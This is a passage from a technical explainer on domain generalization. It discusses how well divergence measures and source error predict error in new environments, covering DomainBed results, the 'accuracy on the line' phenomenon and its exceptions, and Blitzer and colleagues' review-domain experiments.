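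The divergences do contain some information about target error. The paper also reports regressions that predict target error from source error and one other measure. With a single set of weights for all environments, adding an H-divergence measure lowered the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.36. With separate weights for each environment, the correlation rose to 0.75 with the H-divergence measure and to 0.77 with an HΔH measure. The same increase in divergence apparently goes with different increases in error in different environments, and finding the right weights for each one requires target labels.

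Some measures with no bound behind them did better. *Predictive entropy* is high when a network spreads its probability over many labels and low when it is confident. Its average on unlabelled target images had a correlation of 0.73 with target error, slightly above source error. This small lead comes entirely from the digits, as the results by dataset show:

| Dataset | Entropy on the target | Source error |
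|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| VLCS | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| PACS | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Vedantam and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A network trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees has lower error at 15 degrees than at 0. Its source error is the same for both targets, but its entropy is also lower at 15 degrees. Like the other measures of confidence, though, entropy fails when a network is confidently wrong.

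The maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between environments, had a correlation of 0.28 when computed with a sum of Gaussian kernels. This is higher than the correlation for the H-divergence but far below that for source error. The sensitivity of the network's output to small changes in the input had a correlation of 0.83 on RotatedMNIST but about 0 on VLCS and PACS. With 40 measures compared, some were bound to do well on one dataset by luck.

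### How much of the failure is estimation error?

A good measure can rank badly if its estimates are noisy. To check for noise, Vedantam and colleagues repeatedly estimated each divergence for ten networks from each of two datasets, using random resamples of 80% of the data. They report the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the mean of the estimates divided by their standard deviation.

| Divergence | VLCS | RotatedMNIST |
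|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | 22.6 | 22.2 |
| HΔH-divergence, single-source | 9.1 | 1.95 |
| HΔH-divergence, multi-source | 15.5 | 3.1 |

For the single-source HΔH-divergence on RotatedMNIST, the ratio of 1.95 means the standard deviation is about half the estimate, so noise could easily hide a real relation. For the H-divergence, the standard deviation is only about 4.5% of the estimate.

How well the estimates rank networks depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between networks. This ratio doesn't quite measure that, because adding a constant to every estimate would raise it without improving the ranking. Independent noise multiplies an ordinary correlation by the square root of the share of variance that is not noise, and the rule is roughly right for rank correlations too. If the true H-divergence ranked networks as well as source error does, noise would have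 to make up more than 99% of the variance to lower the correlation from 0.71 to 0.05. With noise of 4.5%, the true values would then differ between networks by only about 0.3%. That is possible if nearly all the networks separate the environments almost perfectly. But a divergence that varies so little between networks would be of little use for ranking them, even if measured exactly.

Resampling also cannot reveal an error that every estimate shares. For example, if training doesn't find the best domain classifier, every estimate of the divergence will be too low. If the size of this error differs between networks, it can also change the ranking.

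The HΔH-divergence has a more basic problem, at least if the experiments followed the algorithm in the appendix. The algorithm trains each of two classifiers to match the other on target inputs and to match random labels on source inputs. It returns how often they succeed on held-out inputs. With K equally likely labels, any classifier matches a random label 1/K of the time on average, so the source inputs contribute the same amount to the score whatever the classifiers do. Two identical classifiers would get the highest possible score for any pair of environments, even though they never disagree in either.

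The HΔH correlations are therefore weak evidence about the HΔH-divergence. The H-divergence does not have this flaw, and its estimates are much less noisy, so its low correlation of 0.05 is more informative. But the general bound requires the HΔH-divergence.

### Methods that reduce the discrepancy

If features that look similar across environments transfer better, training methods that produce them should beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to compare such methods (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They held out one environment at a time from each of seven image datasets and gave every method the same network architecture and the same number of attempts to find good settings. They repeated the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

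Four of the nine methods match features across the training environments. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances, and another method reduces the maximum mean discrepancy. The other two are domain-adversarial training and a variant of it that matches features separately for each label. The table gives accuracy in the environments left out of training, with settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments.

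| Training method | Average, seven datasets | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% | 41.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 77.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% | 41.8% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 67.7% | 39.4% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 78.7% | 84.6% | 65.4% | 38.4% |
| Domain-adversarial, by label | 66.1% | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |

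Domain-adversarial training helped on VLCS but hurt on Office-Home and DomainNet. Matching features separately for each label comes closer to the condition that guarantees alignment will work, but it did no better here than matching the features as a whole. In the published version of the benchmark, which covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and that none of the improvements was statistically significant.

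There are three reasons not to read this as a refutation of the bounds. First, nobody measured the discrepancies, so the methods may have made the training environments alike without bringing the target any closer. Second, most of the methods become ordinary training at some setting, such as a penalty weight of 0. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, they can therefore match ordinary training after tuning, which makes ties more likely. Third, we would expect a near-tie if averaging the training error is already close to optimal, as the 2026 lower bound suggests under its conditions.

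On DomainBed, choosing settings by the error in held-out environments, as Li and colleagues recommend, gave worse results than choosing them on held-out images. In the 2020 comparison, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy with the first approach and 67.0% with the second. Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Holding out an environment leaves fewer to train on, which hurts accuracy when there are only a few. Choosing settings by accuracy in the target environment itself gave 68.9%, so the choice of settings made more difference than the choice of method.

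Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warns that even under DomainBed's rules, information about the test environments can leak into results through the range of settings researchers choose to search. Yu recommends testing each trained model in several environments instead of one.

### Accuracy on a line

Source error predicted target error well in the 12,000-network study, and in some collections of data it does so almost exactly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in a new environment against its accuracy in the training environment. The points usually lay close to a straight line after each accuracy p was replaced by the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability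 p.

| Training images | New environment | Models | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Newly collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

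Accuracy was often much lower in the new environment, so the line was not the line of equal accuracy. The discrepancy bounds limit the difference between the two accuracies, which keeps the points within a band around equality. The points could form any pattern within that band, so the bounds do not predict that they fall on a line.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model. There are two equally common labels, y = ±1, and inputs with d measurements. Given the label, the input is Gaussian with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. In the target, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weight vector θ of length 1, accuracy on the new scale is

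source: θ·μ / σ
target: (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ)

If training did not depend on Δ, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, which is tiny when there are many measurements. Without that term, the target value is α/γ times the source value, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line through 0. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 5% source error has 12.5% target error, and one with 10% source error has 18.5% target error.

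The same model shows why a supremum is too pessimistic here. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the linear classifier that points in the direction −Δ is right about half the time in the source, because Δ is almost at right angles to μ, but only 31% of the time in the target. The labelled discrepancy is therefore at least 0.19, however large d is, and the bound for the classifier with 5% source error is at least 24%. A training procedure without information about Δ is unlikely to return the classifier that points along −Δ. If an adversary chose Δ after seeing the trained models, the straight line would disappear, and the larger allowance would be needed.

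The line ranks models only for a given pair of environments. Finding its slope and height for a new hospital requires labels from that hospital, to measure the accuracy of several models there. Source error alone cannot show whether one new hospital will be harder than another.

### Where the line breaks

One of the exceptions in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images that may include a tumour. The test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains its slides differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had between about 50% and 95% accuracy on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A bound that allowed the error to rise by 45 percentage points would be very loose for some of these networks and about right for others.

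Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear trend, with an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the noise varying differently from the images. For example, if one classifier relies on a feature with mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and another on a feature with mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, both are right 97.7% of the time. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 92% and the second's to 58%. When the noise varied in the same way as the images, R² rose to 0.93, which supports this explanation.

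Higher source accuracy can even accompany lower target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on a version of Colored MNIST with many wrong labels and tested on correct labels with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on the test when there was little label noise, but did worse when there was a lot. This reversal occurred only in networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and stopping training early restored the usual relation. In the original Colored MNIST, the ideal colour and shape classifiers show a similar reversal.

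Pre-training can also change how accuracy in the training environment relates to accuracy in a new one. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the training environment stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies for CIFAR-10.2 and satellite images, but fell on a different line for wildlife photographs. Networks trained only on ImageNet, which classified CIFAR-10 images without further training, fell on another line, closer to equal accuracy in both environments. The discrepancy itself is often hard to define for a model trained on a large part of the internet, because it is unclear which environment should count as the source.

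The 12,000 networks are small by 2026 standards, and their correlations may not carry over to large vision and language models. The experiments published in 2025 by Marchant and colleagues and by Mishra and Liu test whether bounds for individual classifiers hold and how tight they are, not how well a divergence ranks thousands of networks.

### Ranking environments instead of models

The discrepancy has a better record at ranking environments when the class and the features stay fixed. Blitzer and colleagues measured the distance from clothing reviews to reviews of four other products, which ranged from 0.336 for kitchen appliances to 0.780 for books. They then trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative clothing reviews, each on 1,000 clothing reviews and 2,500 reviews of one of the other products. The more distant the other product, the higher the error on clothing reviews.

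They also tested whether the bound could suggest how much weight the clothing reviews deserve. Their approximation leaves out λ and puts a single constant C in place of the sampling terms. With weight α on the clothing reviews, m_T of them, m_S source reviews and measured distance ζ, it can be written as

√( C·( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) ) + (1 − α)ζ.

They set C to 1,600 for all their comparisons, so that they could not adjust each curve to fit. The expression is smallest at α = 0.39 for kitchen appliances and at α = 0.56 for books, so the learner should rely more on clothing reviews when the other source is more distant. The smallest values are about 0.90 and 1.13, which are too large to be useful as limits on an error rate. But the measured error curves had roughly the same shape as the approximate ones, and the weight that minimised the approximation also gave a low measured error each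 time.

This is only modest evidence, because the test used one target and four sources. If distance and error were unrelated, the sources would still fall in the right order by chance once in 24 times. The test also suited the theory, because λ was probably small for all four sources. Where λ differs between sources, distance can rank them wrongly, as the H-divergence did in the toy experiment whose two sources were round clouds of points.
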